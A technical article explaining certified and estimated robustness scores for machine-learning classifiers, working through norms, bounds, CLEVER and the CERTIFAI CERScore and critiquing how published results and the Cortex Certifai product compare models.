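# Certified Robustness Scores for Comparing Machine-Learning Models

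## What a robustness score measures

A robustness score is a single number that summarises how well a machine-learning model's predictions hold up when the inputs change. People use these scores to compare models. Two image classifiers can be equally accurate on ordinary photographs but differ greatly in how much a photograph must be altered to change their answers. Some scores are based on a proof, and others on sampling or a search for inputs that make the model fail. Papers often print all of them in neighbouring columns, in the same units.

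Interest in such scores comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. In 2004, spammers were already beating simple spam filters by adding innocent words to their messages. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave the early demonstration for deep neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They made a network misclassify images by changes that a person could hardly see, and the same change could also fool a second network trained on different data. A stock illustration, used in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), pairs a picture of a panda that a network labels correctly with an apparently identical copy that it labels as something else. Newer models have the same weakness. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026)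 describes an attack that works on only the image-processing part of models that process images and text together.

### The distance for one input

Take a classifier F and one input x. The minimal adversarial distance is the size of the smallest change to x that changes the model's prediction:

d(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which F(x + δ) ≠ F(x)

Here δ is the change and ‖δ‖ is its size. *DeepFool* (2015), a paper on finding such changes quickly, calls this quantity the robustness of the classifier at x. It is the distance from x to the nearest decision boundary, the surface where the model switches from one class to another.

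The definition does not use the correct label, so one can approximate the distance on unlabelled data, as *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) points out. But a useless model that gives every input the same class has no boundary, so its distance is infinite everywhere. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that when the model misclassifies x, the nearest input with a different class may be one it gets right. A distance therefore needs to be reported with the model's accuracy, or with a rule for handling inputs the model misclassifies.

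For a linear classifier, the distance to the decision boundary can be computed in one line of arithmetic. Suppose the model computes 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 and predicts one class when the result is positive and another when it is negative. At the point (2, 1), the result is 6 + 4 − 5 = 5. A change (δ₁, δ₂) to the point adds 3δ₁ + 4δ₂ to the result, so the smallest change that lowers the result by 5 reaches the boundary, and any step beyond it flips the prediction. Which change is smallest depends on the norm, the rule for measuring size.

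- In the straight-line norm (also Euclidean or ℓ₂), the best direction runs along the weights. One unit of movement lowers the result by √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the distance is 5/5 = 1.0.
- In the largest-coordinate norm (ℓ∞), only the biggest single change counts. Both coordinates can move by the full amount at no extra cost, one unit lowers the result by 3 + 4 = 7, and the distance is 5/7 = 0.714.
- In the sum norm (ℓ₁), changes to different coordinates add up. It pays to spend everything on the coordinate with the larger weight, which gives 5/4 = 1.25.

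*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) proves the general rule that the distance is the absolute value of the output divided by the dual norm of the weight vector. If changes are measured in the largest-coordinate norm, the dual is the sum norm, and vice versa. The straight-line norm is its own dual.

Unlike a change from miles to kilometres, a change of norm does not rescale every model's score by the same factor, so it can affect how models compare. For example, a competing model that computes x₂ − 0.1 has an output of 0.9 at (2, 1). Only the second coordinate affects its output, so its distance is 0.9 in all three norms.

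| Norm | Weights (3, 4), offset −5 | Weights (0, 1), offset −0.1 | Larger distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line | 1.0 | 0.9 | (3, 4) |
| Largest-coordinate | 0.714 | 0.9 | (0, 1) |
| Sum | 1.25 | 0.9 | (3, 4) |

The winner changes between the rows even though the models stay the same. So a claim that a model has "a robustness of 0.9" means nothing without the norm and the scale of the inputs (pixel values from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255, for example). Figures for real networks are equally incomparable across norms. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) attacked one small digit classifier in all three norms. The average size of the successful changes was 0.081 in the largest-coordinate norm, 1.20 in the straight-line norm and 11.5 in the sum norm.

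### Upper bounds, lower bounds and estimates

The exact distance is rarely available for nonlinear models. Weng and colleagues' networks are built from rectified linear units, which pass positive values through and turn negative ones into zero. For such networks, finding the exact distance is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. In 2018, an exact solver could take hours on one input to a network with 300 hidden neurons. A score is therefore usually something other than the exact distance.

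A counterexample gives an upper bound on the minimal adversarial distance. If a search finds an altered input at distance 1.2 that the model assigns to a different class, the minimal distance is at most 1.2. Anyone can confirm this by running the model once on that input. But the search may have missed a closer counterexample, so a weak search makes a model look more robust than it is.

A lower bound comes from a certificate, a proof that no change up to some size alters the prediction. A crude proof makes a model look more fragile than it is, never more robust. Zero is always a valid lower bound but a useless one, so the aim is to prove a value as close as possible to the true distance.

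An estimate approximates the distance or one of the bounds but guarantees nothing. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed the best-known example, CLEVER. It samples how steeply a model's outputs change around an input and extrapolates to the steepest slope to approximate a lower bound. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". The CLEVER paper's own results support this objection. For Inception-v3, a large image classifier, the score exceeded the distance of a known counterexample for 15 to 25 percent of test images, depending on which wrong class the attack targeted (distances measured in the straight-line norm). The score cannot be a lower bound for those images, although the overshoot was mostly small.

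Weng and colleagues' paper on fast certification reports all of these quantities for the same two toy networks, which are small enough for the exact solver. Each figure is an average over 100 images of handwritten digits. The figures use the largest-coordinate norm and apply to changes that push the prediction to a randomly chosen wrong class.

| Quantity | Two-layer network | Three-layer network |
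|---|---|---|
| Best proved lower bound | 0.0319 | 0.0246 |
| CLEVER estimate | 0.0428 | 0.0385 |
| Exact distance | 0.0777 | 0.0682 |
| Upper bound from attack | 0.0806 | 0.0811 |

Measured by exact distances, the three-layer network is about 12 percent less robust than the two-layer one. The attack's estimates make it look equally robust or slightly more so, because they came within 4 percent of the true distance on the two-layer network but overshot by 19 percent on the three-layer one. A bound can be far from the true distance and still rank models correctly if it is off by about the same factor for each. The proved bounds rank these two networks correctly, even though their errors are no more even than the attack's. The true distance is 2.4 times the proved bound for the two-layer network and 2.8 times for the three-layer one, so the bounds happen to exaggerate the real difference. Without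 the exact values, nobody could have known which ranking was right.

Gaps of this size are normal. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) deals with models that output a number rather than a class. On a digit-rotation task, the distances found by a search averaged 3.4 times the proved distances.

A careful comparison therefore has to use intervals. Suppose a proof and an attack together place model A's true distance in [0.8, 1.2] and model B's in [0.9, 1.5]. Both of B's bounds are higher, but A could still be more robust, for example if its true distance is 1.1 and B's is 0.95. The ranking is settled only when the intervals don't overlap. If a better attack on A found a counterexample at 0.85, A's distance would lie in [0.8, 0.85], below B's proved lower bound of 0.9, and B would be more robust at that input. Comparing only the upper bounds or only the lower bounds can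 never establish this.

### From one input to many

A score for a whole model has to combine the distances of many inputs, and there are two common ways to do it.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defines a classifier's robustness as the average size, over the data, of the smallest perturbation that changes its prediction. Averaging upper bounds on these sizes gives an upper bound on the score. Another score fixes a perturbation size in advance and reports the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and that no perturbation up to that size can flip. An attack gives an upper bound on this share, called attacked accuracy, and a proof gives a lower bound, called certified accuracy. Certified accuracy can be too low because a loose proof rejects some inputs that are in fact robust, as *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) explains.

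The mean and the share can rank two models differently even when every distance is exact. In one example, model C has distances of 0.2, 0.2, 1.8 and 1.8 on four inputs, and model D has a distance of 0.7 on all four. Both models classify all four inputs correctly.

- C has a mean of 1.0 and D a mean of 0.7, so C wins.
- At a fixed size of 0.5, D is safe on all four inputs and C on two, so D wins.
- At a fixed size of 1.0, C is still safe on two and D on none, so C wins again.

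Both summaries come from a curve that plots the share of safe inputs against the size of the change. The mean distance is the area under the curve, and the share at a fixed size is the curve's height at that size. For C, the curve stays at 100 percent up to 0.2 and at 50 percent from there to 1.8, so the mean distance is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0. Very large distances on a few easy inputs can therefore give a model a high mean, while the share depends only on how many inputs are safe at the chosen size.

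Risse and colleagues found such crossings between published models. They attacked networks for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and compared four training methods for robustness. With changes of up to 1/255 of the pixel range, adversarial training (training on adversarial examples) came out best, with 62 percent of test images still classified correctly under attack. At 4/255 it had fallen to 32 percent, behind a method built on provable bounds at 43 percent. At 8/255 it was last, with 8 percent against 27. These are attack results, so the true shares may be lower. All three sizes fall within the range that papers typically test on CIFAR-10, which goes up to 10/255. Of the 22 conference papers on robustness that Risse and colleagues checked, 12 reported a single size, and an author free to choose that size could have determined which method came out best.

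The mean certified radius and the share of inputs certified at a given radius can also rank models differently in practice. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, studied classifiers that take a vote over noisy copies of each input. They showed that training methods with a better mean certified radius did worse than plain training on noisy images when the required radius was small.

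The right size to fix also depends on the data. Risse and colleagues measured the distance between the nearest images of different classes in the largest-coordinate norm, with pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest gap was 0.88 for the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset and 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs. A model that labels both of the closest signs correctly must change its answer within 0.07, so it can't pass a test at 0.3, a common size for MNIST, on either sign.

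### What the tester can see

A tester's access to a model limits which of these numbers they can obtain. Black-box access lets a tester query the model and see its outputs, but not its weights or its gradients (how quickly its outputs change as the input changes). A customer who uses a model over the internet typically has only black-box access. Computing CLEVER requires gradients, and the proofs in Weng and colleagues' certification paper require the weights.

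Black-box access is enough for an upper bound, since a single query can confirm a counterexample. It is not enough for a lower bound unless the tester knows something more about how the model behaves between the queried points, because any finite number of queries leaves untested points where a counterexample could lie. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by replacing the model with a vote over its predictions on noisy copies of the input. This gives a certified radius that holds with high probability, but only for the vote, not for the original model.

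*CERTIFAI* (Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh, 2019) introduced the CERScore, a robustness score for black-box models. It is the average distance from inputs to the counterfactuals (nearby inputs with a different prediction) that a search finds. Each distance is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest counterfactual, so a better search could lower the score without any change to the model. The CERScore is therefore not a certificate in the sense above. The name CERTIFAI is an acronym for "Counterfactual Explanations for Robustness, Transparency, Interpretability, and Fairness of Artificial Intelligence models" and does not refer to certification.

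## CERTIFAI and the CERScore

CERTIFAI started as a way to explain decisions. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application. A counterfactual shows the applicant what would have changed the decision, for example an income $5,000 higher and a credit score 30 points higher. Sharma and colleagues, who worked at the University of Texas at Austin and the software company CognitiveScale, also used the distance between the application and its counterfactual to calculate a robustness score and a measure of fairness. They posted a preprint in 2019 and published a revised version, with some changes that affect the score, at a conference on AI, ethics and society in 2020.

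### How the search works

For a model f and an input x, the search tries to find the point c that minimises the distance d(x, c) while f(c) ≠ f(x). The user can restrict it to a set of permitted inputs, for example by fixing a person's race or capping the income. CERTIFAI uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate answers and repeatedly recombines and alters the better ones:

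1. Generate random permitted points, and keep only those that the model assigns to a different class from x.
2. Give each point a fitness of 1/d(x, c), so that closer points are fitter.
3. Select the fittest points.
4. Mutate some of them (with probability 0.2) by changing a few feature values arbitrarily.
5. Cross some of them over (with probability 0.5) by swapping feature values between points.
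6. Query the model again, discard every point that now gets the same prediction as x, and recompute the fitness of the rest.
7. Repeat from step 3 for a set number of generations, then return the closest point.

The linear model from the previous section, 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, provides a small example. For the input (2, 1), the exact distance to the boundary in the sum norm is 1.25. Suppose the random start yields (0, 0.4) and (1, −1), which both give negative results and are at distances 2.6 and 3. Crossover can combine them into (1, 0.4), where the result is −0.4 and the distance is 1.6. A mutation might then change the first coordinate to 1.5, but the result at (1.5, 0.4) is positive, so the filter discards that point. Another mutation could reach (2, −0.3), at distance 1.3. If the search reaches its last generation before then, it returns 1.6, which is 28 percent more than the exact distance.

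How close the search gets to the nearest adversarial example therefore depends on its budget. Sharma and colleagues set the population size to the square of the number of features, up to a cap of 30,000. For handwritten digits of 784 pixels, they ran 30,000 candidates for 1,000 generations, which can take 30 million queries per image. The preprint shows ten of the resulting digits, which look almost unchanged, yet a network with 99.46 percent test accuracy misclassifies them all. These results show that the search can find adversarial examples, but not how near they are to the closest ones.

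The random start is the vaguest part of the description. *GeCo* (2021), a paper on a rival method for finding counterfactuals, objects that it is unclear how to compute CERTIFAI's starting population, which heavily affects the quality of the final answer. Finding a starting population is hardest when the counterfactual must belong to a particular class. CERTIFAI's main test needed starting images that a network assigns to one chosen class out of 1,000, and random pixels will rarely qualify. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, faced the same problem in a similar search and started from an existing image of the target class.

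### From distances to a score

For tabular data, such as loan records, Sharma and colleagues add up the changes to the numeric features after dividing each by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how widely the feature's values spread. This stops a feature in dollars from swamping one in years. Categorical features, such as occupation, count as either matching or not. The preprint weights the two parts by the share of features of each type:

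d(x, c) = (n_con/n) · NormAbs(x, c) + (n_cat/n) · SimpMat(x, c)

Here NormAbs is the numeric part, SimpMat is the categorical part, and n_con and n_cat are the numbers of numeric and categorical features out of n. In the conference version, Sharma and colleagues drop the weights and add the two parts, which can change which counterfactual is nearest. For example, a record with three numeric features and one categorical feature might have one counterfactual that changes the category and has a numeric distance of 0.6, and a second that keeps the category and has a numeric distance of 1.2. The weighted distances are 0.70 and 0.90, so the first is closer, but the unweighted distances are 1.6 and 1.2, which makes the second closer. Both versions give the same scores for their tabular tests. This is consistent with the formulas, which are identical when a data set contains only numeric measurements,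 as these do.

For images, the distance is 1/SSIM. SSIM, the structural similarity index, rates how alike two images look, from near 0 for very different images to 1 for identical ones. Sharma and colleagues chose it because it matches human judgements of similarity better than the straight-line norm does. But 1/SSIM isn't a norm, because an image's distance to itself is 1 instead of 0. A CERScore for images therefore can't be compared with a certified radius or with attack results in the usual norms.

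With c* for the counterfactual that the search returns and E for the average over inputs, the formula for the score is:

CERScore = E[d(x, c*)]

The normalised version, NCERScore, divides this by the average distance between two data points of the same class, weighted by how common each class is:

NCERScore = E[d(x, c*)] / Σₖ P(class k) · E[d(xᵢ, xⱼ) for xᵢ, xⱼ in class k]

Suppose the average counterfactual distance is 2, and that 60 percent of the data belong to a class whose members lie 5 apart on average and 40 percent to a class whose members lie 10 apart. The denominator is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7, so the NCERScore is 2 / 7, or about 0.29. Sharma and colleagues introduced the division to make models trained on different data sets easier to compare, but it only partly succeeds. Adding a column of random numbers that the model ignores moves data points of the same class further apart but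 leaves the nearest counterfactual where it was. The score falls even though the model's behaviour has not changed.

Neither formula uses the correct label. If a model misclassifies an input and only a large change to that input would alter the prediction, the distance raises the score just as it would for a correct answer. Weng and colleagues skip misclassified images when they compute CLEVER, and the average certified radius counts them as zero. For a model that gives every input the same answer, step 1 of the search never produces a population, so the CERScore is undefined. A loan model that rejects everyone except a few extremely rich applicants gets a score, probably a very high one, because most applicants are far from approval.

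### The ImageNet test

The main evidence for the CERScore comes from tests on three image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Sharma and colleagues drew 50 images from each of 100 random classes. For each of the 5,000 images, they searched for a counterfactual in the class the network ranked second most likely. They then computed CLEVER, the gradient-based estimate from the previous section, for the same images.

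The table lists their results beside attack distances that Weng and colleagues published for the same three architectures. Those distances come from a strong gradient-based attack by Carlini and Wagner, run on 100 other images and measured in the straight-line norm. In every row, a higher number suggests a more robust model.

| Measure | Inception-v3 | MobileNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERScore | 1.17 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
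| 95 percent interval for CERScore | 1.09–1.25 | 1.06–1.09 | 1.05–1.08 |
| CLEVER, same images | 0.229 | 0.151 | 0.137 |
| Attack distance, second most likely class | 0.287 | 0.190 | 0.212 |
| Attack distance, least likely class | 0.628 | 0.837 | 0.767 |

The CERScore and CLEVER rank the three networks in the same order. On this basis, the preprint's abstract described the CERScore as performing comparably to methods with access to a model's internals. The conference version dropped that claim from its abstract but still concludes from the same table that CERTIFAI can evaluate robustness without access to the weights.

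Three models can be ranked in only six orders, so two unrelated scores would give the same ranking one time in six. The order of the lower two models, MobileNet and ResNet-50, is also uncertain. Their intervals overlap, and their difference is a little under two standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. This estimate uses the rounded figures and treats the two samples as independent.

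The attack distances don't settle the ranking either. When the attack aimed at the second most likely class, as in CERTIFAI, ResNet-50 and MobileNet swapped places. When it aimed at the least likely class, Inception-v3 went from first to last. Brendel and colleagues let the attack end in any wrong class. They also found smaller changes for Inception-v3 than for ResNet-50, at 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ against 1.0 × 10⁻⁷. But those figures are medians of the squared change per pixel value, and Inception-v3 normally takes larger images. At the usual input sizes, the total change is about 0.13 for Inception-v3 and 0.12 for ResNet-50, which reverses the order.

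The CERScores are also closer together than they may seem. An unchanged image has a distance of 1, so only the amounts above 1 are informative, and these are 0.17, 0.08 and 0.06. Inception-v3's lead looks large on that scale, but its interval is about five times as wide as the others. If Sharma and colleagues computed the intervals in the standard way from 5,000 distances, the distances for Inception-v3 have a standard deviation of about 2.9. No distance can be below 1 and the average is only 1.17, so a spread that wide requires a few very large values. At least one must be above 40, which means that the image's counterfactual looked nothing like the original.

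If 4,983 of the images had a distance of exactly 1 and the other 17 had a distance of 51, the average would be 1.17 and the 95 percent interval would be 1.09 to 1.25, exactly as published. Inception-v3 would then rank first only because of 17 images on which the search had evidently failed, and it would be extremely fragile on all the others. The real distances are surely less extreme, but a similar pattern would fit the published figures. Sharma and colleagues also assume that the distances follow a normal distribution, but a normal distribution with this mean and spread would put nearly half of them below 1, which is impossible.

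In the same example, with the 17 outliers, the average SSIM is 0.997, not the 1/1.17 = 0.85 that they calculate from the score, and almost every attack would be invisible. The average of 1/SSIM is not 1 divided by the average SSIM, so the score of 1.17 does not support their inference that people could spot attacks on Inception-v3 more easily than attacks on the other two networks.

The intervals also leave out the biggest source of error, which is the distance between the counterfactuals that the search found and the nearest ones that exist. They cover only how much the average might change with a different sample of images. The search error always raises the score, so a larger sample doesn't average it away.

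It could easily be large here. Neither version of the paper gives the number of generations for this test in its main text. With the settings from the digit experiment, 5,000 images and three networks would have needed up to 450 billion predictions, or about 14 years at 1,000 a second. The actual search was presumably much shorter, even though an ImageNet picture has roughly 190 times as many values as a digit image.

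### Three small data sets

Sharma and colleagues also compared a decision tree, a support vector machine (SVM) and a small neural network on three classic tabular data sets. Pima contains medical records for predicting diabetes, the breast cancer data are for classifying tumours, and Iris contains measurements of flowers from three species. Each cell gives the NCERScore, then the percentage accuracy.

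| Model | Pima diabetes (768 cases) | Breast cancer (569 cases) | Iris (150 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.486 / 98.61 | 0.124 / 96.50 | 0.241 / 95.67 |
| SVM | 0.387 / 81.42 | 0.121 / 96.50 | 0.235 / 95.67 |
| Decision tree | 0.074 / 73.25 | 0.081 / 95.80 | 0.132 / 95.67 |

The neural network scores highest on all three data sets and the tree lowest. The tree's low score is believable, because Sharma and colleagues' plot of two Iris features shows its decision boundaries running closer to the data points than those of the other two models. The network's lead over the SVM is less convincing. It is only 0.003 on breast cancer and 0.006 on Iris, and the table has no intervals for these scores. Sharma and colleagues nevertheless tell developers that they can choose the most robust model by NCERScore.

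The breast cancer accuracies are consistent with a test set of 143 patients, a quarter of the data, on which the tree classified 137 correctly and its rivals 138. But no single test set drawn from the 150 flowers can produce an accuracy of 95.67 percent. Even with all 150, 143 correct answers give 95.33 percent and 144 give 96.00. An average over repeated splits could produce the figure, but neither version of the paper mentions one in its main text.

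The preprint reports even higher accuracies for the networks in its explanation experiments: 99.6 percent on Pima and 99.20 percent on Adult, a set of 48,842 census records for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. Both numbers are hard to believe, because classifiers usually reach about 75 to 80 percent on Pima and 85 to 88 percent on Adult. The Pima figure also doesn't fit the stated procedure. An 80–20 split of 768 people leaves about 154 for testing, where one error gives 99.35 percent and no errors give 100. Three errors among all 768 people would give 99.6 percent, so the figure may include the training data. It could also be an average over several splits.

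Results like these often mean that test cases, or the answers themselves, leaked into training. The conference version leaves both figures out of its main text but keeps the 98.61 percent accuracy for the Pima network in the robustness table. That network has the highest NCERScore, more than six times the tree's. If the accuracy is wrong because of a leak, the score describes a model that nobody could use in practice.

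### What a weak search does to a ranking

The distances in a CERScore are upper bounds, and how far they exceed the true distances can differ between models. Suppose the nearest counterfactuals lie at an average distance of 1.0 for model A and 0.8 for model B, so A is more robust. If the search finds counterfactuals at an average distance of 1.1 for A and 1.3 for B, B gets the higher score.

Such a reversal can happen without bad luck whenever one model's weak spots are harder to find. For example, B's nearest counterfactuals might sit in small isolated pockets, as adversarial examples may well do, while A has one smooth boundary. For data with eight features, the population rule gives 64 starting points. If a pocket holds one in 10,000 of the eligible points, none of the 64 will fall in it in more than 99 percent of runs, and later mutations reach it only by chance. The search then settles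 on B's main boundary, which is further out. So the score can be highest for a model with the kind of flaw that a robustness test should expose.

In the conference version, Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their search may miss the best point, but say the same is true of any practical method for arbitrary black-box models. That is fair as a claim about guarantees, but a tester can still measure how far a search typically falls short of the best point, for example by running it on linear models, whose exact distances are easy to compute, or by comparing it with a strong attack on a model whose gradients are available. Neither version reports such a check.

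*GeCo* compares its own method for finding counterfactuals with a variant of CERTIFAI. The researchers wrote the variant from the published description because CERTIFAI's code was not public. Their own method was much faster and found counterfactuals closer to the original inputs. This is weak evidence about the original program, because competitors wrote the variant and had to supply the missing starting procedure themselves. The comparison does show that two reasonable searches can return different distances, and therefore different scores, for the same model.

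Two years before CERTIFAI, Brendel and colleagues made the missing comparison between a black-box search and gradient-based attacks, which helps readers judge how far to trust the distances such a search finds. Like CERTIFAI, their Boundary Attack needs only the model's final decision. It starts from an input that already gets a different prediction and takes random steps that bring it closer to the original without crossing back over the boundary. On one network for handwritten digits, its median squared change was 3.6 × 10⁻³, against 2.2 × 10⁻³ for the best of three gradient-based attacks, so it ended up about 28 percent further from the original. On small colour photographs, it found slightly smaller changes than all three.

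Earlier work by Brendel and colleagues casts doubt on Sharma and colleagues' claim that the CERScore is the "first ever black-box model robustness score". Brendel and colleagues had already summarised the distances found by a black-box search in one number per model, and they presented such attacks as a way to gauge robustness. However, they used the number mainly to compare attacks, and they took a median where CERTIFAI takes a mean. The median is arguably the better choice, since 17 failed searches out of 5,000 would hardly change it.

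### Is a counterfactual an adversarial example?

The preprint argues that a counterfactual lies close to an input and changes the prediction "and is therefore an adversarial example". The conference version says only that one can consider it an adversarial example. The argument works for the digits. A picture of a 7 with a few faint specks is still a 7, so a model that changes its answer has made a mistake.

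A loan decision is different, because it ought to change when income changes enough. Two of the preprint's examples, both people whom the Pima network classifies as at risk of diabetes, show the difficulty. For the second person, a drop in blood glucose from 168 to 89 removes the warning, which is sensible because the medical result is very different. Ageing from 34 to 44 also removes it, which looks like a flaw, since it is hard to see why ten more years should lower the risk. The CERScore records only the length of each change, not whether the change makes sense, so a model that ignored glucose altogether might well score higher.

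The looser usage has some support. Brendel and colleagues state in a footnote that "adversarial" in their paper means only that the input meets the attacker's criterion, and that the model's decision may make perfect sense to a human. The definition of minimal adversarial distance in the previous section doesn't require the model to make a mistake either. This rarely causes trouble with photographs, because the changes researchers study are far too small to alter what the picture shows. Doyle-Finch and Freitas (2025), in *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation*, describe adversarial examples more narrowly, as counterfactuals that are nearly identical to the original input. By that description, a counterfactual with half the blood glucose is not an adversarial example, and an average over distances to such counterfactuals measures something other than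 resistance to attack.

The CERScore also depends on which inputs the search is allowed to consider. Without constraints, the search removed the first person's diabetes warning by cutting their body mass index from 35.3 to 10.1, which is not realistic for a living adult. With constraints, it instead lowered their glucose from 115 to 71, a larger change by the search's distance measure. Constraints can only remove candidates, so the nearest permitted counterfactual is never closer than the nearest one overall. Tighter constraints can therefore raise the CERScore of an unchanged model, and two scores are comparable only if the same constraints applied to both.

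CERTIFAI's fairness measure uses the same distances as the CERScore. Sharma and colleagues define the burden on a group as the average distance from its members to their counterfactuals. Among people in the Adult data with an unfavourable prediction, they found a higher burden for Black people and those recorded as "Other" than for the remaining racial groups. They read this as possible evidence of unfairness, because those people would have to change more to get a better outcome. In a robustness report, the same long distances would count in the model's favour, even though they make a rejection harder for an applicant to overturn.

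### The Cortex Certifai product

CognitiveScale turned the method into a commercial tool, Cortex Certifai, in 2019. AIwire's *Attacking the AI Trust Gap* described its output at launch as a "FICO-like" risk score, a reference to the credit score used by American lenders. The insurer Jackson National and an unnamed global bank were early customers. The company's executive chairman said a scan queried the model hundreds of thousands or even millions of times and took from six hours to several tens of hours.

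The product is narrower than the research method because it accepts only tabular data, as Jette Henderson, Sharma and colleagues explain in a 2020 demonstration paper. It therefore cannot scan images like those in the ImageNet test, which is the only comparison of the CERScore with another robustness score in either version of the original paper. A user supplies an evaluation data set and a model that answers queries over the web. The product returns scores for robustness, fairness and explainability, and combines them with a performance measure such as accuracy.

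The robustness score follows the same idea as the NCERScore, with additions. CognitiveScale's *Certifai Algorithm Primer* explains that the search favours counterfactuals that change few features, because these are easier to act on. This preference suits an applicant who wants advice, but it adds another source of overshoot to the robustness score, since the search may choose a distant point that changes a single feature over a closer one that changes many features slightly. The primer guarantees that a counterfactual gets a different prediction but, like the conference paper, does not guarantee that it is the closest.

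The tool measures each numeric change against the spread of that feature in the user's data. CognitiveScale's glossary defines this spread as the median absolute deviation, or the standard deviation if more than half of the values are identical. The same model can therefore score differently on a more varied set of customers. A proprietary non-linear function can then convert the average distance to a scale from 0 to 100. The function is monotonic, so a model with a larger average distance never gets a lower robustness score. But a user who sees scores of 60 and 80 can't tell how much further the second model's counterfactuals are, on average, from the original inputs.

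The hidden function matters more once the robustness score enters the overall rating, the ATX. CognitiveScale's *AI Trust Index* defines the ATX as a weighted average of the four scores. The weights are equal by default, and users can set any of them to zero. Suppose model A scores 60 for robustness, 80 for fairness, 70 for explainability and 90 for accuracy, and model B scores 80, 70, 60 and 84. A rates higher, by 75 to 73.5. If CognitiveScale chose a different monotonic function that turned the robustness scores of 60 and 80 into 50 and 78, B would rate higher, by 73 to 72.5, although neither model had changed and B was more robust in both cases. Averaging also allows a high explainability score to offset a low robustness score, and if the robustness weight is zero, the ATX contains no information about robustness.

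CognitiveScale's *Robustness*, a page of the product documentation, suggests that business decision-makers might recommend the model with the highest score for production, that compliance officers might approve models above a certain threshold, and that data scientists could pick a low-scoring model to improve. The last use is the safest, because anyone can check a counterfactual found close to an input, while a high score may only mean that the search missed closer counterfactuals. CognitiveScale's *What is Certifai?* repeats the advice about selection and thresholds in the documentation for version 1.3.16.

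That version is the last one in CognitiveScale's *Changelog*. It is undated, but the previous one came out in October 2022. With version 1.3.16, the company dropped support for one edition of the product and removed the toolkit from its website, so anyone who wanted it had to contact a sales representative. This made the scores harder to check independently. On 10 December 2022, Tecnotree, a Finnish company that sells software to telecom operators, completed its purchase of CognitiveScale's assets, including Certifai and 108 patents (Tecnotree, 2022).

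Tecnotree, Certifai's new owner, still markets it as a platform for AI governance, on a page that cites an industry report from August 2025. The sales material in Tecnotree's *Thought Leadership* (2024) still lists robustness, fairness and explainability as Certifai's focus and promises that the product needs no access to a model's internals. It presents robustness as whether a system is secure and compliant, which an average distance to counterfactuals cannot measure.

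## CLEVER and GREAT Score: scores estimated from sampled outputs

CLEVER and GREAT Score do not rely on a search, whose quality would limit the quality of the score. CLEVER, which Sharma and colleagues compared with the CERScore, samples a model's gradients around an input and estimates how near the decision boundary could be. GREAT Score samples the model's confidence on computer-generated images. Both are intended as lower bounds on the minimal adversarial distance, but neither is one, for different reasons, although GREAT Score's inventors describe it as certified.

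### How CLEVER works

Suppose a model's output for the class it predicts is 2 higher than its output for a rival class. The prediction can't switch to the rival until this gap shrinks to zero. If the gap can shrink by at most 8 per unit of change in the input, the switch takes an input change of at least 2/8 = 0.25. The 8 is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes.

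Weng and colleagues prove the general rule. For an input x₀ that the model assigns to class c, no change smaller than this value can alter the prediction:

lower bound = the smallest value, over all other classes j, of (f_c(x₀) − f_j(x₀)) / L_j

Here f_c and f_j are the model's outputs for classes c and j, and L_j is the Lipschitz constant of the gap between them, which equals the greatest length of the gap's gradient at any input, measured in the dual norm. For the linear model 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, the gap at (2, 1) is 5 and the gradient (3, 4) has length 5 everywhere, so the bound equals the exact distance to the boundary, 1.0. For a nonlinear model, the bound is usually smaller than the distance, because the gap rarely falls at its steepest rate all the way to the boundary. L_j can also be the greatest gradient length within a ball of radius R around the input, as long as the bound is capped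 at R.

So far this is all proof. The estimate comes in with L_j, because nobody can check the gradient at every point in the ball. CLEVER samples it instead:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball of radius 5 around the input.
2. Compute the gradient of the gap at each point, and keep only the greatest length.
3. Repeat until there are 500 of these maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, a curve with a finite upper end, to the 500 maxima, and use its upper end as the estimate of L_j.
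5. Divide the gap by the estimate, and cap the result at 5.

This takes 512,000 gradients for one image and one rival class. The fourth step relies on extreme value theory. If the distribution of the rescaled maxima converges as the batches grow, its limit must belong to one of three families. Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull family, which has a finite upper endpoint, because a Lipschitz function has a maximum slope. The fitted endpoint can lie above every sampled slope, which makes it a better estimate of that maximum than the largest slope in the sample.

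To check the choice, Weng and colleagues ran a standard test of fit on the maxima for each image. For nearly all images, the maxima did not depart significantly from the reverse Weibull curve. But the test compares the curve only with the sampled slopes. Suppose one ten-millionth of the ball has a slope of 50 and the rest has slopes of up to 8. There is about a 95 percent chance that all 512,000 samples would miss the steep part, and the fit would then look just as good. With a gap of 2, the score would be 2/8 = 0.25, but the theorem supports a bound of only 2/50 = 0.04.

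Statisticians have the same difficulty outside machine learning. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) explains that a sample that omits some points can provide only a lower bound on a Lipschitz constant, not an upper one. CLEVER divides by this constant, so an underestimate makes the model look more robust than it is.

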